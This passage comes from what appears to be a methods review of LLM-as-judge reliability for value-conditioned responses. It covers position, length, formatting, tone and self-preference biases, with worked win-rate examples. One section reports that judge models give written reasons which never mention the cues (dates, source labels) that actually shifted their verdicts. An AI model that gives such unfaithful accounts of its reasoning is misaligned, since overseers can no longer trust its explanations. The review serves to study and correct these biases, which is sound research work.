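Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict after a swap no more often than reruns alone would predict. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges but had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench, so a paper that reported only agreement between reruns would make it look the most reliable. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their pairwise judge of Schwartz values, so its figures matter here. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the reasoning that some newer models do before they answer, so those models may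 behave differently in normal use.

The effect of order also depends on the criterion. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, gives results for five criteria. Averaged over its judges, which include several small models, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. Judges picked whichever response was shown first in both orders on 15.0% of pairs, and whichever was shown second on 4.2%. They were most consistent on overall quality (70.3%) and least consistent on relevance and truthfulness (61.9% each). The rates of always picking the first or always picking the second were fairly balanced on naturalness (13.2% and 8.6%) but not on safety (14.3% and 1.9%). None of these criteria is a value like achievement, but the spread suggests that a flip rate measured by asking "which is better?" may underestimate the rate for a narrower question. Consistency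 also varied by language, from 59.1% in Norwegian to 73.4% in Urdu.

Verdicts vary even more when the responses are closely matched. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks, at temperature 1. The responses were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges graded them separately. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that task. The figure was no more than about 5% for half the tasks, but it exceeded 20% for eight tasks per judge. Yagubyan randomised the order between repeats, so these figures combine order effects with random variation.

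On average, a majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict from 50 repeats. Such a vote helps against position bias only if the order of the responses varies, because a judge that always picks the first response would otherwise pick the same one all 11 times.

### Why a close reference leaves more verdicts to the order

Position can change a judge's verdict only when its effect is larger than that of the difference in content. A slight preference for the first position will rarely matter when the blunt reply "Take it" is compared with advice to stay at home, because one response expresses achievement far more than the other. The same preference may decide the verdict when two conditioned responses both recommend taking the post.

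The Bradley-Terry model from the previous section can put numbers on this. Suppose the judge adds 1 to the score of whichever response comes first, and its verdicts never change on reruns. If the conditioned response leads the reference by *d*, it wins with probability σ(*d* + 1) when it is first and σ(*d* − 1) when it is second, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). The difference between the two is the flip rate. For method B, which scored 2 in the earlier example, the results are:

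| Reference response | B's lead | Win rate without bias | Flip rate | Orders averaged | Inconsistent pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on benevolence | 4 | 98.2% | 4.1% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Default | 2 | 88.1% | 22.2% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| Plain value prompt | 1 | 73.1% | 38.1% | 69.0% | 80.7% |
| Method A | 0.5 | 62.2% | 44.0% | 59.8% | 67.4% |

The same bias affects 4% of verdicts in comparisons with the opposing value and 44% in comparisons with the rival method. This is a drawback of close references. Comparing A and B directly still needs the fewest prompts, but its results are also the most distorted by a single fixed order. B would win 82% of comparisons with A if it were always shown first, but 38% if it were always shown second, which would make it look like the worse method.

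### What swapping repairs

Researchers often report swapping the responses to remove position bias. In the table, averaging over both orders removes the advantage of going first, but it puts the win rate closer to 50% in every row than an unbiased judge would, because each flipped pair counts as half a win regardless of content. Dropping the flipped pairs puts the win rate too far from 50%, because the remaining pairs have a clearer winner. Neither rule shows which response in a flipped pair expressed achievement more.

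A statistical model can sometimes give a more accurate total. If the bias adds the same amount to every first response, averaging the log odds of the two single-order win rates recovers B's lead exactly. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) fits a model with a position term to MT-Bench verdicts and finds that judges favoured the second response on average, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found that most of their judges favoured the first. The preference varied between judges, with a standard deviation about twice the average. Claude-v1 had appeared second far more often than first, and llama-13b had appeared first far more often than second, so part of the difference between their scores came from this imbalance.

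Such a correction depends on the assumed form of the bias. It gives a win rate of 68% for the 100 pairs in the first example, because that judge ignored position on 60 pairs and decided the other 40 by position alone. Correcting the total cannot recover the individual verdicts, which a researcher needs to find out which kinds of dilemma the conditioning failed on.

Soumik (2026), in a paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, tested whether swapping brings judges closer to people. Five judges ran in both orders, and disagreements between the orders became ties. Agreement with human labels changed as follows:

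| Judge | MT-Bench: one order | MT-Bench: swapped | LLMBar: one order | LLMBar: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The gains on MT-Bench were small, and only the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. On LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better response with a superficially appealing one, agreement fell for every judge. Soumik concludes that swapping discards correct verdicts and advises against it on such data.

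Much of the loss comes from the scoring, however. Every LLMBar pair has a correct winner, so a tie counts as an error. If a judge picks whichever response is labelled A in both orders, one of its two verdicts is right by luck, so a single run would get about half of these pairs right. Swapping turns them all into ties, which count as errors. A win rate that counts a tie as half a win avoids this loss, so the LLMBar result is a poor reason to stop swapping when comparing two methods.

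Soumik also reports that position bias is now negligible, at 0.04 or less on a scale from −1 to 1, in a test that used 50 pairs of identical responses. Zheng and colleagues had already found that their judges returned a tie for identical answers, even though they showed strong position bias elsewhere. A judge may recognise two copies of a text and still favour one position when the texts differ. The ties after swapping suggest this, and they made up 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts under plain swapping.

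Soumik reduced that share to 12.5% by having the judge score each response on five criteria and reason step by step before its verdict, again in both orders. Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, so most of the recovered verdicts seem to have been informative. The same prompt made almost no difference for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on LLMBar it lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%.

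It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning made large order effects worse. Judges that answered without it had a lower mean squared difference between their judgments in the two orders, a measure that gives extra weight to large shifts, even in cases where the average difference was higher. A researcher would need to measure a prompt's flip rate on a sample of the actual pairs before relying on it for value judgments.

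## Length, formatting and explicit value words

Showing a pair of responses in both orders does not remove length bias, because the longer response stays longer after the swap. This bias matters more here than in ordinary chatbot comparisons because conditioning often makes responses longer. In the promotion dilemma, a model told to prioritise achievement may explain why it recommends leaving a sick father, add a caveat about his care, and suggest a carer or a later start date. If the default answer has 100 words and the conditioned one has 200, the extra length may be part of the reason a judge picks the conditioned answer as the stronger expression of achievement.

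How much length, formatting and explicit value words help a response depends on the reference response. A 200-word answer has no length advantage over a 200-word answer from a plain value prompt, and it is shorter than a 300-word answer from a rival method. In Bell and colleagues' results for Tulu-3-8B on general principles, the trained model's final responses averaged 255 tokens (words or pieces of words). The untrained model averaged 84 tokens with the same principles in its prompt, and 145 when prompted to criticise and revise its drafts. The trained model's win rate was 94.7% against the first set of responses, which were about a third as long as its own, and 86.9% against the second, which were just over half as long.

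### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and a prompt *x*, the predicted chance of a win is

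$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\right)$$

where σ turns a score into a probability, as before.

The model term is the difference between the two models' scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The length term takes the difference between the two responses' lengths and divides it by the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function then keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length has less effect. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. In the prompt term, γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the difference in ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison. Dubois and colleagues set the length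 term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts to get the corrected win rate.

Suppose a conditioned model leads the default by 0.4, φ is 0.8, and the prompt term is zero. The predicted win rate then depends on how much longer the conditioned response is:

| Extra length, in standard deviations | Length term | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 68.3% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 73.3% |
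| 2 | 0.77 | 76.3% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 76.8% |

If every conditioned response were one standard deviation longer, the raw win rate would be 73.3% and the corrected rate 59.9%. The correction can also raise a win rate. If the judge were biased against long responses, with φ = −0.3, the raw rate would be 54.3% and the corrected rate still 59.9%.

Correcting for length greatly reduced the advantage of longer responses on AlpacaEval. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard responses. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. After the correction, the two figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

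Those scores are now outdated because GPT-4 Turbo supplied both the baseline responses and the verdicts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues still applied the length correction to their model rankings in 2025. For responses conditioned on principles, Bell and colleagues took a simpler approach in 2026 and recomputed their win rates on pairs of similar length.

The full regression would be hard to use in a study of conditioned responses because it includes a term for each prompt's difficulty, which Dubois and colleagues estimated from the results of more than 120 models. A researcher with a new set of dilemmas and three or four systems would have too little data to estimate that term and would probably have to drop it.

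The regression also needs both long and short responses from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check this requirement and that the corrected win rate can be wrong when it is not met. It suggests prompting the model for some shorter or longer answers. Conditioned responses could easily fail the requirement. If they were all between two and four standard deviations longer than the default, the tanh value would always lie between 0.96 and 1.00, and we could not tell from such a narrow range whether the wins came from the conditioning or the length. Dubois and colleagues also put a small penalty on φ, so that nobody could raise a score by cutting short the responses a model does badly on. In this case, the penalty would make the regression attribute wins to the model before length, so the correction would probably remove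 too little of the length effect.

### Reflect-Reasoning's length check

Across their five models, Bell and colleagues found that the final responses from Reflect-Reasoning were about 102% longer than those from untrained models prompted to criticise and revise. To check whether length explained the wins, they kept only the pairs where both models had revised their drafts and the trained model's response was no longer than the untrained model's.

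| Model | Extra length, all test sets | Win rate, both revised | Win rate, trained response no longer | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 76.9% | 73.1% | 80 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 63% | 55.0% | 45.2% | 62 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 64% | 82.9% | 75.8% | 62 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 134% | 58.6% | not reported | 9 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 163% | 64.6% | not reported | 11 |

They then relaxed the limit in small steps until responses could be up to three times as long as the rival's, and they report that the win rates stayed largely the same.

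This shows that Mistral's and Tulu's responses did not win only because they were longer, though length may still have contributed. Their win rates fell by 4 and 7 points, but with so few pairs the margins of error are 9 to 10 points either way, so the drops could be due to chance. Olmo-3-7B had no demonstrable advantage either at equal length or among all the revised pairs. The check cannot rule out length as the only explanation for Qwen and the larger Olmo, whose responses grew most, because almost no pairs were left.

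The trained model usually wrote more, so the filter also leaves only pairs where its response was unusually short or the competing response unusually long. Such pairs may be more common on certain kinds of prompt. Bell and colleagues ran the check only for the comparison with the prompted revisions, not for the one with a plain system prompt, where Tulu's responses were three times as long as the reference.

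### When the extra words express the value

Length control assumes that the extra words contain nothing the judge should count, which is doubtful in the promotion example. The carer, the weekends at home and the later start date take up space, but they also let the user accept the post. A response that says only "take it" expresses achievement with less thought about how to reach it. Bell and colleagues make a similar point about refusals. 91% of their trained models' refusals offered an alternative based on the principles, compared with 66% for the plain system prompt. An alternative makes a refusal longer, but the principles may require it.

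The regression cannot separate these effects, because it uses only the lengths and the verdicts. In the worked example, the length term was 0.61. Suppose 0.20 of this came from the judge's bias toward long responses and 0.41 from extra content that expressed achievement. The correct win rate would then be 69.2%, which is closer to the raw figure of 73.3% than to the length-corrected figure of 59.9%.

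One way to control for length without the regression is to have the model write both responses to the same length, say 150 words. But this tests how well conditioning works within a word limit rather than in normal use. The limit may also harm one response more than the other, for instance by forcing the conditioned response to drop its arrangements for the father. Filtering pairs by length ratio leaves the responses as the model wrote them, but it can discard most of the data. For Tulu, it left 62 of 289 pairs.

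Researchers can easily report both the raw and the length-corrected figures. If a method wins clearly on both, its advantage probably does not depend on how they treat length. If it wins only on the raw figure, readers need to see what the additional words were.

A researcher can also measure the judge's length bias directly by padding the default response with filler to the length of the conditioned one and checking whether the verdict changes. This works only if the filler affects the verdict through its length alone.

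### How recent judges react to padding and tone

Many recent judges react to filler. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models as judges, five of them from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most of their tests come from CALM, an earlier catalogue of judge biases. Each test adds an irrelevant cue, such as padding or an emotional tone, to a pair of responses, one of which is known to be better.

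CALM padded only the worse response, so a judge biased against padding would still pick the better response and appear unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better response and found that all five of the 2026 language-model judges were biased against padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favored it. These biases remained even though every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

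To separate bias from random variation, the researchers sent each original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. If a judge changes 14% of its verdicts after a cue and 4% on repetition, the excess is 10 points. The table gives the average excess over all 12 tests. The accuracy figures cover only the maths and science questions, where the cues were padding and emotional tone:

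| Judge | Average excess | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0 | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.7 | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.3 | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9.3 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.7 | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.6 | 97% | 83% |
| Jev 1.13 (typed decision model) | 10.9 | 100% | 84% |

By this average, the 2026 judges are no less biased than GPT-4o, although they are much less sensitive to the order of the responses. However, some of their losses may reflect sound judgment. Both responses in these pairs reach the correct answer, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent, so padding it or rewriting it in an angry tone could make it less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish bias from sound judgment in the case of tone. The same difficulty arises in judging values,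 because an enthusiastic tone about a promotion might itself express the value of achievement.

Typed decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for large studies. Their probabilities also help identify unreliable verdicts. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those given with more than 0.9. But giving the better response an emotional tone or an invented citation reversed even confident verdicts. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

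### Formatting and other surface cues

Length is also not the only thing that changes when a model follows a value prompt. A prompt that lists priorities may lead the model to answer with headings and bullet points, while its default response is plain prose. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, included formatting among the 12 cues of their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. For the style cues in the table, a language model rewrote pairs that people had already compared, adding the cue to the worse response and weakening or removing it in the better one. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong:

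| Cue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 11.2% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 66.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 41.1% |
| Citations | 3.1% | 5.6% | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Confident wording | 5.9% | 10.3% | 17.7% | 35.3% |
| Agreement with the user | 8.1% | 14.8% | 26.9% | 39.7% |
| Specific figures and technical terms | 1.7% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
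| All 12 cues | 10.2% | 12.3% | 22.2% | 35.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about twice as sensitive to formatting as to length, so correcting its verdicts for length alone would leave the larger effect uncorrected. A researcher could add formatting terms to the regression of Dubois and colleagues, such as the difference in the number of headings or list items, provided each term changes sign when the responses swap places. The earlier objection also applies to formatting, because a list of practical steps may be part of how a response serves achievement.

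These percentages overstate how much the cues hurt the stronger judges. Over all 12 cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. Because the style cues were attached to the worse response, some of Claude's 291 corrections may reflect a bias against the cue, as with padding. Zhou and colleagues also did not repeat the unchanged prompts, so some of the changes may be random.

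The way the researchers filtered the pairs may also have made the scores too low. After adding the style cues, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the responses again and dropped every pair on which it no longer agreed with the human choice. This removed pairs whose quality the rewriting had changed, but also pairs on which the cue had misled Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the verdict makes judges more robust. Their table supports this only weakly, since Kimi K2, which they do not class as a reasoning model, scored 12.4% overall, almost the same as o4-mini.

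### Naming a value without acting on it

For value judgments, the most worrying keyword is the name of the value. A judge that rewards the word would overrate the earlier "label only" reply, which called staying with the father an achievement. Neither JudgeBiasBench nor the tests by Lukassen and colleagues include a cue that adds a value's name to a response, so they don't show whether judges reward it.

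The closest evidence on explicit value words is indirect. Specific figures and technical terms, which can make an answer look more substantial than it is, often misled GPT-3.5 Turbo but hardly ever misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claims about a response's merits are a closer parallel, because a sentence such as "this advice honours your commitment to achievement" is also a claim about the response that contains it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a note to answers saying that the response had been carefully revised and refined. Llama-3.1-8B scored the otherwise unchanged answers about 0.8 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10.

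The effect could be stronger for values, because the word "achievement" appears in the judge's instructions, whereas a note about revision has nothing to do with the question. It could also be weaker, since both Han and colleagues and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn their judges not to reward a response just for naming a value. The reactions to padding show that such a warning may not work as intended.

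An easy, direct test would be to add one sentence to each default response that names the value without changing the advice, then have the judge compare the two versions. A judge that follows the definition should nearly always return a tie. If, over 100 dilemmas, it instead picks the labelled version 25 times and the original 3 times, with 72 ties, the labelled version's win rate is 61%, counting each tie as half a win. A conditioning method that only added such labels would then appear to work. The researcher can also delete the value's name from the conditioned responses and measure how far their win rate falls.

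### What the judge's explanations leave out

Researchers often read a judge's written reasons to check that it applied the right criterion. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether these reasons mention irrelevant cues that affect the verdict. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with, for example, a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (expert or unknown), then swapped the labels.

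On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. With "expert" and "unknown source", the figures were 62% and 44%. Gemini's shifts were mostly smaller. Several of the differences were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs, but the effect of the date on GPT-4o is too large to be chance.

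The judges never mentioned a label in their explanations and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Marioriyad and colleagues asked only for a brief reason, and they tested neither length nor value words. Still, their result suggests that a judge's written reasons are weak evidence that it ignored length. A judge swayed by the extra 100 words in the promotion example could truthfully praise the response for covering the user's career more fully. Changing the length and repeating the comparison is a better check.

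### Bias in the judge's activations

Researchers can also look for bias in the judge's activations. Xu, Li and colleagues compared the activations of three open models as they scored the same answers with and without irrelevant cues. The seven kinds of cue included length, tone, citations and claims about what other reviewers thought. Each kind shifted the activations in a characteristic direction, and these directions became more distinct in the later layers.

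To test whether these shifts affect the score, the researchers changed the activations directly. If *h* is the activation vector at one layer and *v* is the direction for a given cue, the modified activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α made the judge score an unmodified answer as if it contained the cue, and a negative α made it score an answer with the cue almost as if the cue were missing. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had roughly 40% to 50% of the effect of the matching one, so the biases overlap but are not a single general bias. This gives some reason to doubt that correcting for length would also remove a preference for citations or tone.

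The activations also helped predict when a cue would lower a score. On three benchmarks not used to fit the predictor, it ranked a randomly chosen lowered score above a randomly chosen unaffected one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time.

Xu, Li and colleagues claim only that changing these directions is enough to produce or remove the bias. Their study does not show that biased scores always arise this way. They ran the two-way test on three kinds of cue that lower scores, and all their judges graded single answers instead of comparing pairs. The method needs access to the judge's activations, so researchers cannot use it on a closed model such as Claude Opus 4.8, the judge in Bell and colleagues' study.

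## The judge's own values and its taste for familiar text

Language models acquire default values in training, and these can affect their verdicts as judges. In the promotion dilemma, a judge trained much like the responding model would probably also put the sick father first, so it may mark down the achievement-conditioned response for recommending something else. The conditioned response may also use wording that the judge would be less likely to produce, and judges tend to favour text like their own. Both effects usually help the default response. Length bias usually helps the conditioned one, so the biases can partly cancel, and a plausible win rate is not evidence that the judge is unbiased.

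### How models' moral judgments differ from people's

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short scenes of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Earlier researchers had asked a representative sample of Americans about the same scenes. Most scenes show a violation of one of the six "moral foundations" that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues use to describe moral intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

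On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on few questions and a single human sample. Loyalty and authority come closest to Schwartz's tradition and conformity, so the finding matters more for studies of those values than for studies of achievement.

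In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas with those of commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They reworded the posts so that models would not recognise them. The models' verdicts were close to the commenters' when nearly all commenters agreed. When commenters split evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points, often because a model gave the same answer almost every time. Dilemmas for testing value conditioning resemble these split cases, since researchers write them so that people could reasonably choose either side.

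The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because repeated answers from one model will vary less than comments from many people.

Both studies asked models for their own moral judgments. A judge can decide which response expresses achievement more strongly without approving of achievement, so these leanings might never affect its verdict.

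### Logic scores for self-focused and social values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's logic scores suggest that a judge's own values sometimes affect its ratings. Their GPT-4o judge was told to ignore stance, but it gave lower scores to responses that served self-focused values. With the two-value prompt, responses averaged 3.68 out of 5 when both target values were self-focused, such as achievement and power, and 3.86 when both were social, such as care and tolerance. Adding activation steering lowered the self-focused average to 2.78.

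The researchers suspect that the judge was partly penalising the values themselves, because they think the two-value prompt changes only which values a response emphasises, not the model's reasoning. This is doubtful, because the average logic score rose from 3.81 to 3.88 when they removed the prompt's list of values to play down. A model that plays down benevolence may well skip the father's hospital visits and lose marks for ignoring the main trade-off. The model may also have learned fewer good arguments for putting a career before a sick parent, in which case the lower scores would be correct.

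Human ratings give the researchers' reading some support. They had 52 people score the logic of 299 responses, using the same instructions as the judge:

| Condition | People | Judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
| Two-value prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
| Adapter and two-value prompt | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

Between the first row and the last, the average human score fell by 0.22, less than half the judge's drop of 0.56. The fall in human scores suggests that the most strongly steered responses are argued slightly less well. General strictness would not explain the judge's larger drop, because it would lower the judge's scores by the same amount in every row.

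This does not prove that the values caused the extra severity, because the researchers report the human scores by method, not by value. The adapter also changes how the model writes, and GPT-4o may notice gaps in reasoning that people miss. Some steered responses do argue badly. In the residency example, a response from activation steering with the two-value prompt recommends the residency but also warns that "staying with the residency" might mean missing the chance to create something important, so it deserves a low score whatever its values.

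Bias probably explains part of the gap on strongly steered responses. The difference between 3.68 and 3.86 is weaker evidence of bias, since nobody has compared it with human scores for the same responses. A better test would use matched replies, like the earlier pair that advised taking or declining the post in almost the same words. If the judge gave lower scores to the replies that advised taking the post across many such pairs, weaker reasoning would be an unlikely explanation.

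### How a lean distorts comparisons between values

Suppose that achievement conditioning and benevolence conditioning work equally well, so that each puts its response 1 point above the default on its target value in the Bradley-Terry model. An unbiased judge would give both a win rate of 73.1%. If the judge instead adds 0.4 to whichever response does more for other people, the win rate falls to 64.6% for achievement and rises to 80.2% for benevolence. A researcher would wrongly conclude that achievement is harder to instil, and showing the judge the responses in both orders would not reveal the mistake.

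Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that steering matched self-focused users less well. On Qwen3-8B, their strongest method had a rank correlation of 0.47 for users who put achievement first and 0.68 for users who put concern for all people first. They suggest that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults make self-focused values harder to express. A rater with the same defaults could produce the same pattern by scoring achievement too low. They found a gap again when they repeated the prompting experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the responding model, but they used the same rater, so this result doesn't rule out rater bias.

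### EVALUESTEER: values crossed with style

If a judge's own values distort its verdicts, a researcher might tell it whose values to apply. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. It uses 288 imaginary users, made by combining 18 value profiles, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 style profiles. The value profiles vary along two scales, from traditional to secular and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The style profiles specify whether the user prefers answers that are long or short, easy or difficult to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

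For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote two answers that took opposite sides on a survey statement, such as one about immigration, without quoting it. The researchers then had each answer rewritten in all 16 styles so that they could vary stance and style separately. The task was to pick which of two answers suited the user. Some pairs differed only in stance and others only in style. In the hardest pairs, one answer had the user's preferred stance and the other had the user's preferred style.

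Ghate and colleagues tested four language models as judges and two reward models. Without any information about the user, accuracy was 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the full profile, the best model reached about 75%. When the profile contained only the preferences that mattered for the question, accuracy was above 99%. That last figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only material on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly under those conditions. Still, it shows that the answers contained enough information for a correct choice.

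Most of the remaining errors therefore can't come from a failure to recognise a value in a text. The full profile held about 200 statements about values, and a judge had to find the few that applied. Reasoning before the verdict helped some models do this, and it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values. One user had said that God was not important in their life but also held traditional views on raising children. The model picked an answer that affirmed religious faith when it judged without reasoning, and one that acknowledged secular alternatives when it reasoned first.

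When one answer matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt did not say which should come first, the models also chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. This lean remained when the profile had only four statements of each kind, so the cause was not simply that the relevant values were hard to find in a long list. Choosing style is not strictly an error if the user never said which matters more, but a judge of value conditioning has to put values first, and these results suggest that the prompt should say so.

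The models' own values seem to explain only a small part of the errors. With no profile, they favoured secular answers that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority, but with a profile, they were only 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones. A judge can therefore have a clear bias that has little effect once it is told what to look for. The judges in this test were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and they predicted a user's preference rather than judging the expression of a value.

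### Self-preference and low perplexity

A judge may also favour a response because of who wrote it. To measure self-preference, a researcher has to separate it from quality, since a model that picks its own answers may be right to do so. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with tasks that a program can check, such as writing a text without commas. They looked only at outputs that had failed a requirement and counted how often the judge passed them anyway:

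$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

If a judge passes 30% of its own failed responses and 20% of those from unrelated models, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to all models would have a ratio of 1.

On instruction-following tasks, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming tasks, most judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 reached 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares two small error rates. Among the open models tested, self-preference was significantly stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they graded one at a time. This is a problem for win rates, which depend on pairwise comparison.

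In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, so the judges must have been responding to something in the answers.

One proposed explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text is to the model:

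$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *w*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4; if it gives every token 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity for that model, because it generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability. A judge that rewards low perplexity would therefore favour its own text, even without recognising it as its own, along with similar text from any other source.

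The evidence for this account is mixed. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measures how perplexity relates to a judge's choice between answers in English and Chinese. The correlation is only about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. The judge also favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

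*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides stronger evidence against familiarity as the whole explanation. In one experiment, judges scored the same material labelled as their own work or as another model's. The judge's own material averaged 5.16 with the "own" label and 4.60 with the "other" label. For another model's material, the averages were 5.09 and 4.52. The label changed the average by almost 0.6, while the true source changed it by less than 0.1. Perplexity cannot explain the label's effect, because the material did not change. Most value studies show the judge unlabelled responses, so labels matter little there, but the result makes it harder to treat perplexity as a measure of self-preference.

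### Why a default response from the judge's family is a risky reference

Suppose a researcher compares achievement-conditioned responses from Llama with reference responses from GPT-4o's default behavior, and uses another GPT model as the judge. If the judge favors responses from its own model family, the Llama responses will win less often, and the win rate will underestimate the effect of the conditioning.

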